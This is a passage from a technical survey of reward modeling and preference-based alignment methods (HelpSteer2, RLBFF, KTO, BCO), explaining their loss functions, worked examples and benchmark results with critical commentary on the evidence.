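If three raters give a response 4, 3 and 3, the squared error is lowest at a score of 3.33. If 80% of raters answer yes, the cross-entropy loss in the second row is lowest at a score of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If 80% of raters prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the first scores 1.39 more than the second, regardless of their absolute values.

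Comparing responses to different prompts would put the rewards for those prompts on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested such comparisons, using a strong reward model in place of human judges. Cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, with the largest gains when the two responses to each prompt were very similar. It is less clear whether people could make these judgments reliably, for example when comparing a recipe with a proof.

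### HelpSteer2

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at the chip maker NVIDIA trained reward models on ratings. They collected 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Most prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and most responses came from NVIDIA's own models.

About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. They then removed the samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, which were about 10% of the total. Altogether, the researchers and their contractor, Scale AI, discarded about half of all annotations.

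Agreement was measured with weighted Cohen's κ, which is interpreted like Krippendorff's α and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. For helpfulness, κ rose from 0.47 in the first collection to 0.71 after clearer instructions and quality checks, and to 0.79 after the final filtering. Part of this rise is automatic, because discarding the ratings that disagree most raises agreement even if the remaining ratings are no more accurate.

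The ratings are also less independent than they appear. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because Wang and colleagues had found that this produced better-calibrated scores. Annotators could therefore compare the second response with the first, which a user giving a thumbs-down to a single answer cannot do.

The reward model had five outputs, one per attribute, and was trained to minimize squared error. It was evaluated on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the better response a higher score. With Llama 3 70B as the base model, accuracy varied widely depending on the training data.

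| Training data | Form of the labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | ratings, at least three annotators per response | 88.8% |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | comparisons | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2 | ratings, one annotator per response | 66.1% |

Wang and colleagues credit the result partly to ratings, which carry more information than a choice and let the model predict verbosity separately from quality. Ratings are probably not the main cause, because HelpSteer used the same five attributes and the same scale, yet its reward model did worse than the one trained on comparisons (last row). Better annotation and more varied responses are more likely explanations.

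Using the reward model in PPO brought little. The researchers combined three of its outputs into one reward,

0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence,

with weights that separated good and bad responses best on RewardBench. Training raised the policy's score on MT-Bench from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, the score moved only from 39.6 to 39.9. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell from 60% to 56%, perhaps because the training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions.

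### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

HelpSteer2 could not show whether ratings or comparisons make better reward models, because the data sets in the table differ in much more than the form of their labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, addressed this with a second set of labels for the same responses. After rating both responses to a prompt, the annotators had also chosen the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

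The researchers again kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and discarded pairs whose judgments differed widely. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

The preferences followed the ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Bansal and colleagues found far more conflict between ratings and choices, but their judges gave the two in separate tasks, while these annotators gave both in one sitting. The comparisons still added information, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

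To use the strength of a preference, Wang and colleagues set m to 1, 2 or 3 and tried two changes to the Bradley–Terry loss:

- margin: −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m )
- scaled: −m · log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The margin loss trains the reward model to score the preferred response more than m points above the other, where m is the strength of the raters' preference. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a pair m times in the data. If raters call one response much better, m is 3. When the model scores that response 1 point higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94, so the margin loss penalizes this correct ordering more. When the model scores it 3 points lower, the scaled loss is larger, at 9.15 compared with 6.00.

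All the reward models in the next table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1% |

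The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch performed about equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in them. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores how strongly raters preferred a response, did worse. The two methods did not use exactly the same data, since Bradley–Terry training left out pairs without a clear winner, while regression used the ratings of all responses.

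Combining the two kinds of label gave the best results. A control experiment indicates that the preferences themselves helped, because accuracy stayed at 92.9% when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and used those for the second step. Reversing the order of training, with comparisons first and ratings second, gave only 92.2%, probably because the model's scores started far outside the 0-to-4 range used for regression. The last row of the table comes from ExPO, a technique that moves the weights further in the direction they changed during the second step.

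These gains are small, given that an accuracy of 93% on about 3,000 test items has a standard error of roughly half a point. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used RewardBench itself to select the reported version of each model and to tune the extrapolation. After they removed 42 training prompts that shared a phrase with the benchmark, the accuracy of the combined model without extrapolation fell from 93.7% to 93.3%.

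### Using the combined reward model

The combined model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or worse one in its pair. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data, where a developer may want to keep every response rated above 3. They recommend Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning because these were the most accurate when initialized from a regression model.

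The earlier *HelpSteer2* paper, by an overlapping team, had warned that the arbitrary constants make it harder to train a policy. Whether they do depends on the algorithm. The most successful policy in *HelpSteer2-Preference* used REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning method, with four responses to each prompt. Response i received the signal

r_i − (mean score of the other three responses),

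and any constant shared by the four scores cancels. This training raised the policy's Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0, while PPO with the same reward model reached only 58.6. The researchers blame bias and instability in the network that predicts PPO's baseline. Arbitrary differences in level between prompts would make its task harder, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

The model trained with DPO on the preference pairs scored about 53 on Arena Hard, below the starting model. The two-stage route used both fresh responses and a reward model trained on the ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

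### Later benchmarks and reward models

The combined model led the RewardBench ranking of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024, but it did much worse on later tests. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, report that it scored 70.7% on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. It scored 92.5% on the easy comparisons but only 43.1%, worse than guessing, on the hard ones, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. The model evidently had a strong preference for style despite its high RewardBench score, a weakness that Tripathi and colleagues also found in judges who compare answers.

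By September 2025, many reward models were *generative*, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Some, such as RM-R1, also wrote their own grading criteria, and others, such as RewardAnything, accepted criteria from the user. They took more than ten seconds per judgment, compared with less than a tenth of a second for a model that outputs only a score.

### Yes/no labels with a named criterion

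Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF) attaches a criterion, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", to every label, which records whether the response satisfies it. Wang and colleagues argue that bare good/bad labels, such as those used by KTO, reflect an unknown mixture of criteria. One person may dislike an answer because it is wrong, and another because it is long. They chose yes/no answers because people use the points of a longer scale differently.

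They found no suitable data set, so they extracted criteria from written feedback in HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA collection. It contains 40,821 prompts with two responses each and up to three written comments per response, from more than 7,000 annotators. The extraction had four main steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, listed the criteria that each comment applied, quoted the supporting words, and recorded whether the response satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all.
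2. The researchers removed criteria whose quotation did not match the comment (2.2%), along with "helpfulness", which is an overall verdict.
3. They removed the criteria marked as partially satisfied (13.8%), because "partially" could mean anything from 10% to 90%.
4. They kept a criterion only if every other annotator of that response had mentioned a similar one, as measured by a text-similarity model.

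The last step reduced about 1.2 million criteria to 100,000, or 33,000 after merging matching ones. They included 1,414 different phrases, and 65% of the labels were yes. Three volunteers checked 126 examples against the original comments, and at least two agreed with the extracted criterion and answer in 88.9% of them.

The reward model, which started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, learned to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, a response and a criterion. Its score is

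r = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

This score is the log-odds from the table of losses, so zero means the model assigns both answers equal probability. A probability of 90% for "Yes" gives a score of 2.2, and 99% gives 4.6. The model needs to generate only one token to produce the score. The researchers also trained a generative version from Qwen3-32B, which reasons before answering and takes about a hundred times as much computation.

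A continuous score lets GRPO learn from groups in which every response fails. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of satisfying the criterion. With yes/no verdicts, all four would be "No", and GRPO would learn nothing. With log-odds as scores, their GRPO advantages are −1.52, −0.20, +0.58 and +1.14. Wang and colleagues regard this as a benefit because the policy can move away from the worst answers. But GRPO magnifies these small differences in the reward model's confidence, so the benefit depends on whether the differences reflect quality.

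### How much the criteria contributed

The researchers compared their model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences for the same prompts and responses. They also trained a model on a single yes/no label for helpfulness, which is close to a simple good/bad label. JudgeBench, the second benchmark in the table, tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part | JudgeBench |
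|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no label for helpfulness | 79.9% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| Many criteria in training, always tested on "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 79.6% | 70.9% |
| Many criteria in training, criterion chosen for each category | 83.6% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| The same, generative version | 86.2% | 83.4% | 81.4% |

The improvement over Bradley–Terry on RM-Bench came mainly from the hard comparisons. On the easy ones, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher, at 89.2% against 85.5% for the one-token model with chosen criteria. Asking about a specific criterion seems to reduce the influence of style, and even the bare label for helpfulness helped.

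On JudgeBench, training on many criteria made no difference when the test used the same criterion for every question. The gain came from choosing a criterion for each category. Wang and colleagues say they used the one that best described each category, but for reasoning questions this was, oddly, "ethical compliance". The model scored 74.5% with that phrase, compared with 69.4% for "accuracy of information". On knowledge questions, shortening "accuracy of information" to "accuracy" raised the score from 70.1% to 74.0%. JudgeBench has only a few hundred questions, so chance may explain part of these differences. If the researchers also tried several phrases and kept the best, the figures overstate what a user would get with a criterion chosen in advance.

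They also built PrincipleBench, a benchmark of 487 pairs in which all three annotators agreed that only one response satisfies a given criterion. The one-token model chose correctly in 91.6% of pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model, which did not receive the criterion, did so in 89.5%. In most of these pairs, the response that satisfied the criterion was probably also better overall, so the benchmark provides little evidence about cases where criteria conflict.

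Finally, the researchers used the generative reward model to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Each training prompt had one criterion, which the policy did not see. The policy's score on a newer, harder version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the generative model and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry model. The generative model used named criteria and reasoned before judging, while the Bradley–Terry model did neither, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

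### Whether a named criterion removes the ambiguity

Naming the criterion makes a label less ambiguous for training a reward model. For example, when a response fails on "accuracy", the label shows that the rater objected to an error rather than to the response's length. A developer can also inspect the criterion and change it without collecting new labels.

The threshold between yes and no remains vague, so people who agree that clarity matters may disagree about whether a particular answer is clear enough. RLBFF understates this problem because it discarded the partially satisfied criteria, which include many of the borderline cases. Its final filter also favours criteria that every annotator thinks of, so it would drop a serious error that only one expert noticed.

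The label a response receives depends on which criterion the developer applies. A short answer that omits an important warning can satisfy "conciseness" and fail "completeness". HelpSteer2 handled such conflicts by giving fixed weights to helpfulness, correctness and coherence. RLBFF avoids weights by using one criterion per training prompt, but the policy can then gain reward on that prompt by neglecting everything else. If the criterion is "avoidance of repetition", a one-sentence answer that leaves out most of what the user asked for will usually pass.

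## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization on good and bad labels

Using a reward model means training a separate network before training the policy. DPO avoids this extra stage when the data are comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also avoids it and trains the policy directly on single responses labeled good or bad.

Ethayarajh et al. expected good/bad labels to be a weaker signal than comparisons, but such labels are cheaper and faster to collect, and they hoped that having more of them would compensate. An early experiment suggested that the signal might not be so weak. They gave the winner of each preference pair a reward of +1 and the loser −1, then trained on these rewards with a simplified version of PPO that uses only stored responses. This method did as well as DPO on six of seven models and worse on the largest, which had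 30 billion parameters. However, it was unstable and sensitive to its settings, so they looked for a better loss.

### From gambles to responses

They took the loss from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people choose between uncertain outcomes. A person sees an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z_0, and its subjective value is

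v(z) = (z − z_0)^α if z ≥ z_0, and v(z) = −λ(z_0 − z)^α if z < z_0.

In experiments with monetary gambles, the median person had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. For that person, winning $100 is worth 58 units, and winning a second $100 adds only 48, because sensitivity diminishes with distance from the reference point. Losing $100 subtracts 130 units. This greater sensitivity to losses is called *loss aversion*.

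To apply the theory to a language model, Ethayarajh and colleagues use the log-ratio u of a response as the outcome. They replace the power function, which makes training numerically unstable, with the logistic curve σ. It is also steepest near the reference point and flattens in both directions. The weight β, which they set to 0.1 in most experiments, controls how quickly it flattens and, as in DPO, how far the policy drifts from the reference model. In place of λ there are two weights, λ_D for good (desirable) responses and λ_U for bad (undesirable) ones. The losses for single responses are

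- good: λ_D [ 1 − σ( β(u − z_0) ) ]
- bad: λ_U [ 1 − σ( β(z_0 − u) ) ]

The first loss falls as the good response becomes more likely, and the second falls as the bad response becomes less likely. DPO fits the same scheme, with the log-ratio of the losing response as the reference point and log σ as the value function. KTO has no paired losing response, so it needs a different reference point.

### The reference point

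Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything else the model might have written. They therefore set z_0 to the policy's average log-ratio, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which grows from zero as training proceeds.

Suppose a good response has a log-ratio u of 5 when z_0 is 3. Training could raise u to 8 crudely, by making a whole style of writing more likely on every prompt. If this also raises z_0 to 6, u − z_0 is still 2 and the loss has not improved. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the policy to learn what specifically makes a response good. But training treats z_0 as a constant when it computes the gradient, which weakens their argument. The gradient includes no term for lowering z_0, so z_0 affects only how strongly each example counts.

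Calculating z_0 exactly would require sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead works with the microbatch, the few examples that the hardware processes together. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response, and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

ẑ_0 = max( 0, (1/m) Σ_i log( π(y_{i+1}|x_i)/π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i) ) ).

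If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 1.2, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the estimate for all four examples is their average, 0.4. A negative average is set to zero because a KL term cannot be negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matching responses because people have often picked them as clearly good or clearly bad, which makes their log-ratios unusually large. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but argue that people's reference points are also biased towards whatever they have recently judged. The same argument could be used to defend almost any estimate. If the reference model has already trained on the same good responses, the estimate soon approaches zero and a developer can leave it out.

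Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, use a simpler estimate of the reference point. Diffusion language models refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it word by word, and approximating even one of their log-probabilities takes a lot of computation. Jindal and colleagues therefore average the log-ratios of the matching pairs in the batch, which they have to compute anyway. With this baseline, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained with KTO reached an adjusted win rate of 65.9% against its starting version. The precise form of the reference point may therefore not matter much.

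In KTO, the label alone decides whether a response becomes more or less likely, so the reference point z_0 is not a substitute for the prompt baseline V(x). On the easy prompt from the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 gives the answer that scored 0.6 a good label. KTO then raises that answer's probability whatever the value of z_0, although the optimal policy would lower it.

### Extreme examples

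With z = u − z_0, the gradient coefficient, which sets how strongly an example pushes the policy, is plus or minus

λ β σ(βz) (1 − σ(βz)),

where λ is λ_D or λ_U and the label determines the sign. This weight is greatest at z = 0, where it is λβ/4.

With β = 0.1, λ = 1 and z_0 = 3, a good response with a moderate log-ratio of 5 has βz = 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.2. Since σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55, its weight is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.025, close to the maximum. A good response with a log-ratio of −57 has βz = −6. Since σ(−6) ≈ 0.0025, its weight is about 0.00025, a hundredth as large. A long response can have such a low log-ratio because log-ratios add up over tokens, so 300 tokens need to average only −0.19 each.

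DPO treats such a case very differently. Its weight is βσ(−βg), where g is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's.

| z in KTO, or g in DPO | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −60 (the policy strongly contradicts the label) | 0.00025 | 0.0998 |
| +2 | 0.0248 | 0.0450 |
| +60 (the policy strongly agrees with the label) | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

DPO and KTO both learn very little from examples the policy has already learned. When the policy strongly contradicts the data, DPO gives the example nearly its maximum weight in the gradient, while KTO gives it almost none.

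Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against noise. If the rest of the data has made a response much less likely, a "good" label on it may well be a mistake. The protection develops during training. At the start, every log-ratio is zero, so wrong labels count as much as correct ones. The flat curve also reduces the weight of correct labels that are hard to learn, so they warn that KTO may underfit. To counter this, they recommend a lower β and more passes through the data. A lower β helps because it keeps more weight on these examples. At β = 0.01, the example with z = −60 keeps 92% of the maximum weight.

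### Whether KTO punishes bad responses harder

With KTO's default weights, λ_D = λ_U = 1, a good and a bad response at the same distance from z_0 receive equally strong pushes in opposite directions. The loss can be made asymmetric by setting the weights to different values. Because of its name, KTO is often described as loss-averse even without this change. For example, a comparison table in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) labels its loss "Asymmetric".

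The small remaining asymmetry tends to give more weight to good responses. Since z_0 is positive during most of training, a bad response that has become less likely is further from the reference point than a good one that has become more likely by the same amount. With z_0 = 3 and β = 0.1, a good response at +5 has a weight of 0.025 and a bad one at −5 has 0.021.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

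λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5,

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. Good responses should thus have the same total influence as bad ones or up to one and a half times as much, which is the reverse of loss aversion. The weights serve mainly to correct imbalance. With one good example for every ten bad ones, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D should be between 10 and 15. Without this correction, bad examples would dominate, and making text less likely does not by itself teach the policy what to write.

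The best ratio depends on the data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately unbalanced their data, 4 to 3 worked best on a mixture of three data sets and 1 to 1 on UltraFeedback, a large collection of AI feedback on model responses. With balanced UltraFeedback data, halving λ_D, so that bad responses counted twice as much as good ones, reduced accuracy from 52.6% to 30.5% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They suggest that most benchmarks reward giving good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that the opposite weighting may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output. Jindal and colleagues also varied the ratio and found that good examples helped more than bad ones.

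Even with λ_U above λ_D, the loss would not quite reproduce loss aversion. Prospect theory applies the larger weight to every outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO applies it to every response with a bad label, even one above the reference point.

### The comparisons with DPO

In the main experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion) on a mixture of three preference data sets. For DPO, they used the pairs directly. For KTO, they split each pair into a good and a bad example, so n comparisons became 2n labels. They then used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's responses with the responses from the data set that had served as targets for ordinary fine-tuning.

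KTO and DPO performed about equally well at all sizes when the models were first fine-tuned on example answers. Without that fine-tuning, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Models trained with DPO alone produced much longer responses, and some invented whole conversations. The two larger Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with fine-tuning followed by KTO.

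Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, showed the largest gains after one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K tests school mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, HumanEval tests short programming tasks, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's chat responses to those of a fixed reference model.

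| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K and 8.5 higher on BBH, but about 5 lower on TydiQA, a result reported only in the paper's appendix. In the last row, KTO trained on only one response from each pair, either the winner or the loser, and still scored 10 points higher than DPO on GSM8K.

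All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the test used 200 problems. A score near 50% would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a lead of 13.5 points, but it could easily explain the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of KTO.

Human judges also favoured KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with KTO and with DPO on OpenAssistant, a data set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. Annotators then compared each model's responses to 214 prompts with the data set's own answers. KTO's responses won 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4 judged responses to a larger set of prompts, the win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

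To test unbalanced data, the researchers discarded more and more of the good examples before training Llama 7B. With 90% of them gone, one good example remained for every ten bad ones, and most bad examples were no longer paired with a good one. With λ_D raised to 13.33, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the complete pairs. DPO was an easy baseline to beat, since the same paper reports that preference training gave models of up to 7 billion parameters virtually no gain over fine-tuning alone. The test shows that KTO tolerates a severe imbalance, but gives little evidence of how much the discarded examples would have contributed.

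### Changes to the loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated the Zephyr experiment with altered versions of the loss.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO (β = 0.1, λ_D = 1) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point (z_0 = 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line in place of σ (risk-neutral) | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| No reference model (λ_D = 1.75) | 47.5 | 51.6 |
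| β = 0.5 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| β = 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

In the third row, KTO uses log σ, which makes it an ordinary yes/no classifier with the score β(u − z_0). Like DPO, it then gives the most weight to the examples that the policy gets most wrong. Its results fell almost to those of DPO (40.0 and 44.1), even though it still trained on separate labels. Most of KTO's advantage in this experiment therefore seems to come from the shape of its curve, which ignores extreme examples, and little of it from the use of labels instead of pairs.

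With a linear value function, every example has the same weight throughout training. The policy keeps lowering the probability of bad responses long after they have become very unlikely, because nothing in the loss stops it. Accuracy on BBH fell to 6.1%, though this may be partly because the scoring did not accept the format of some answers. The model still scored 42.0% on GSM8K and beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 10.3% to 7.8%.

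Removing the reference point lowered scores by about 4 points on each test, though the drop on GSM8K could be due to chance. The version without a reference model saves memory because it loads only the policy, but it was more sensitive to changes in λ_D.

### Contradictory preferences

The authors also offer theoretical reasons for KTO's results. One theorem concerns raters who disagree. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of raters, more than half, prefers A. The DPO loss is lowest when

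β(u_A − u_B) = log( p/(1 − p) ).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). If the reference model's odds of B against A exceed this factor, the minority's choice, B, remains more likely than A under the DPO policy. Under the same conditions and with λ_D = λ_U, a KTO update always makes A more likely relative to B, because A receives more good labels than bad ones.

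For a 60/40 split and β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, so DPO leaves B, the minority's choice, more likely than A only if the reference model already makes B more than about 57.7 times as likely. If the reference model makes B 100 times as likely, DPO reduces the ratio to about 1.7. DPO thus also moves the policy far towards the majority's choice. The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction in which KTO moves, and does not establish that KTO would make A more likely than B in a training run of ordinary length.

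The factor shrinks when β is larger or the raters are more evenly divided. It is 2.25 for the same split at β = 0.5, and about 1.5 for a 51/49 split at β = 0.1. A lead of 57 to 1 is substantial for short answers but common between long texts, since two 200-token responses reach it if the tokens of one are on average 2% less likely than those of the other. Such a lead is weak evidence of which answer the model "prefers", and the assumption that there are only two possible answers fails for long texts.

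KTO's behaviour is not obviously better for the minority. If the reference point is fixed, KTO's loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely relative to B, so unlimited training would give A all the probability even after a 51/49 vote. After the same vote, DPO would stop at about 60% for A if the two started out equally likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves note that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

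A second theorem concerns adding the same constant to every score for a prompt, which leaves preferences unchanged. This would change the subjective values if the reference point stayed fixed, so a model could fit preferences perfectly without maximizing value. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why KTO's lead was larger with human judges. But KTO calculates its loss from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, not the hidden scores, so the constant cannot affect its training.

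The practical advice in "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" is more cautious than its theorems. The paper recommends KTO for feedback that is already binary, especially if good and bad labels are unbalanced. It says DPO should work better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit, but suggests that most public preference datasets are noisy enough to favour KTO. It also questions whether a curve fitted to monetary gambles describes how people value text.

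### Labels made from pairs

In nearly all these experiments, the good and bad labels came from splitting comparisons, a conversion the researchers call naive. The results show that a policy can learn from such labels even when the training data doesn't record which responses were compared. The experiments with one response per prompt strengthen this conclusion. On OpenAssistant, where contributors wrote the replies to a prompt independently, keeping one reply per prompt removed 72% of the data, but KTO's win rate as judged by GPT-4 fell only from 65.2% to 63.1%.

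The results do not show that KTO would work equally well on labels that people give to single responses. In a comparison, both answers are to the same prompt, and one of them gets a good label even if the prompt is very hard, so the labels don't depend on difficulty. This remains true when only one of the two answers is kept, because it is equally likely to be the winner or the loser. Users who rate single answers would tend to reject most answers to a hard prompt and accept most answers to an easy one, which would produce the threshold errors described earlier. Users also choose when to react at all, while a paid comparison yields a winner and a loser for every prompt. Discarding 90% of the good examples at random imitates the imbalance of user data, but not the effects of prompt difficulty and of users choosing when to react.

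### Later comparisons

Independent researchers have since compared KTO and DPO, with mixed results. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on pairs generated from GSM8K's training problems. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained two models on one subject and tested them on another. They trained the summarization models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, and trained the safety models on prompts about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence.

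| Model and test | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K, mean of five runs | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries of Reddit posts, win rate | 81.1% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries of news articles, win rate | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, safe responses on cybercrime | 74.5% | 55.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, safe responses on violence | 76.5% | 58.1% |

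The first row shows no significant difference, but repeated runs varied by about 2 points, so five runs per method could reliably detect only a difference of 4 points or more. DPO did better in the second row, but KTO may have been undertrained. Li used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for all methods, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO does, because the quantity inside its curve tends to be smaller. However, some of the original experiments also used DPO's default rate for every method, and KTO still did well.

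KTO leads by a wide margin in the last two rows, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that its use of separate labels may explain this. But these labels also came from splitting pairs, and the pairs recorded only which response was safer, so the less dangerous of two dangerous responses still received a good label. The shape of the loss is at least as plausible an explanation. In another experiment, they first fine-tuned OLMo on responses from a stronger model, after which 95.6% of OLMo's responses on violence were safe. Further training with DPO reduced this to 63.1%, while with KTO it stayed above 95%.

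Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, reached a different result on safety. They trained the original LLaMA 7B with four methods and found that DPO and PPO scored highest on safety, while DPO and KTO were the most factually accurate on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Their safety data came from the same collection that Karouzos and colleagues used, but they selected pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, so splitting the pairs into single responses gave correct labels. The two studies also measured safety differently. Karouzos and colleagues counted the responses that an automatic filter did not flag, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Janiak and colleagues also penalized refusals of harmless requests.

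*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO and KTO on labels that were binary from the start, because each candidate program either passed or failed its tests. DPO trained on pairs of a passing and a failing program, and KTO on individually labeled programs from the same pool. In one comparison, the two methods differed by at most 1.2 points on each of seven scores. Test results contain less noise than human reactions, so KTO's tolerance of wrong labels had little chance to help. However, KTO can also use problems on which every candidate fails, which DPO cannot use because there is no passing program to pair with a failing one.

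## Binary Classifier Optimization on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data

KTO's loss came from a theory of how people value gambles. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) at the Korean internet company Kakao use the same good and bad labels with a more familiar loss, the one that trains ordinary yes/no classifiers. Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), trains the policy to separate liked responses from disliked ones. They also prove a link between this task and DPO.

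The first version of the paper, from 2024, includes a correction for likes and dislikes that come from different kinds of prompts. The version that Jung and colleagues published at the ACL conference in 2025 leaves out the correction and tests newer models.

### The policy as a classifier

A yes/no classifier computes a number called a *logit* and converts it into a probability with σ. BCO needs no separate network for this, because it calculates the logit from the policy and the reference model:

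q(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

The predicted probability that a user liked the response is σ(q). When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every logit q is 0 and every prediction is 50%. The loss is −log σ(q) for a liked response and −log σ(−q) for a disliked one. Lowering the loss makes liked responses more likely than they were under the reference model and disliked responses less likely.

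To compare this loss with DPO's, take a liked response with logit q_w and a disliked one with logit q_l, and write a = q_w and b = −q_l. The DPO loss for the pair is

−log σ(a + b) = log(1 + e^−(a+b)).

The classifier's two losses add up to

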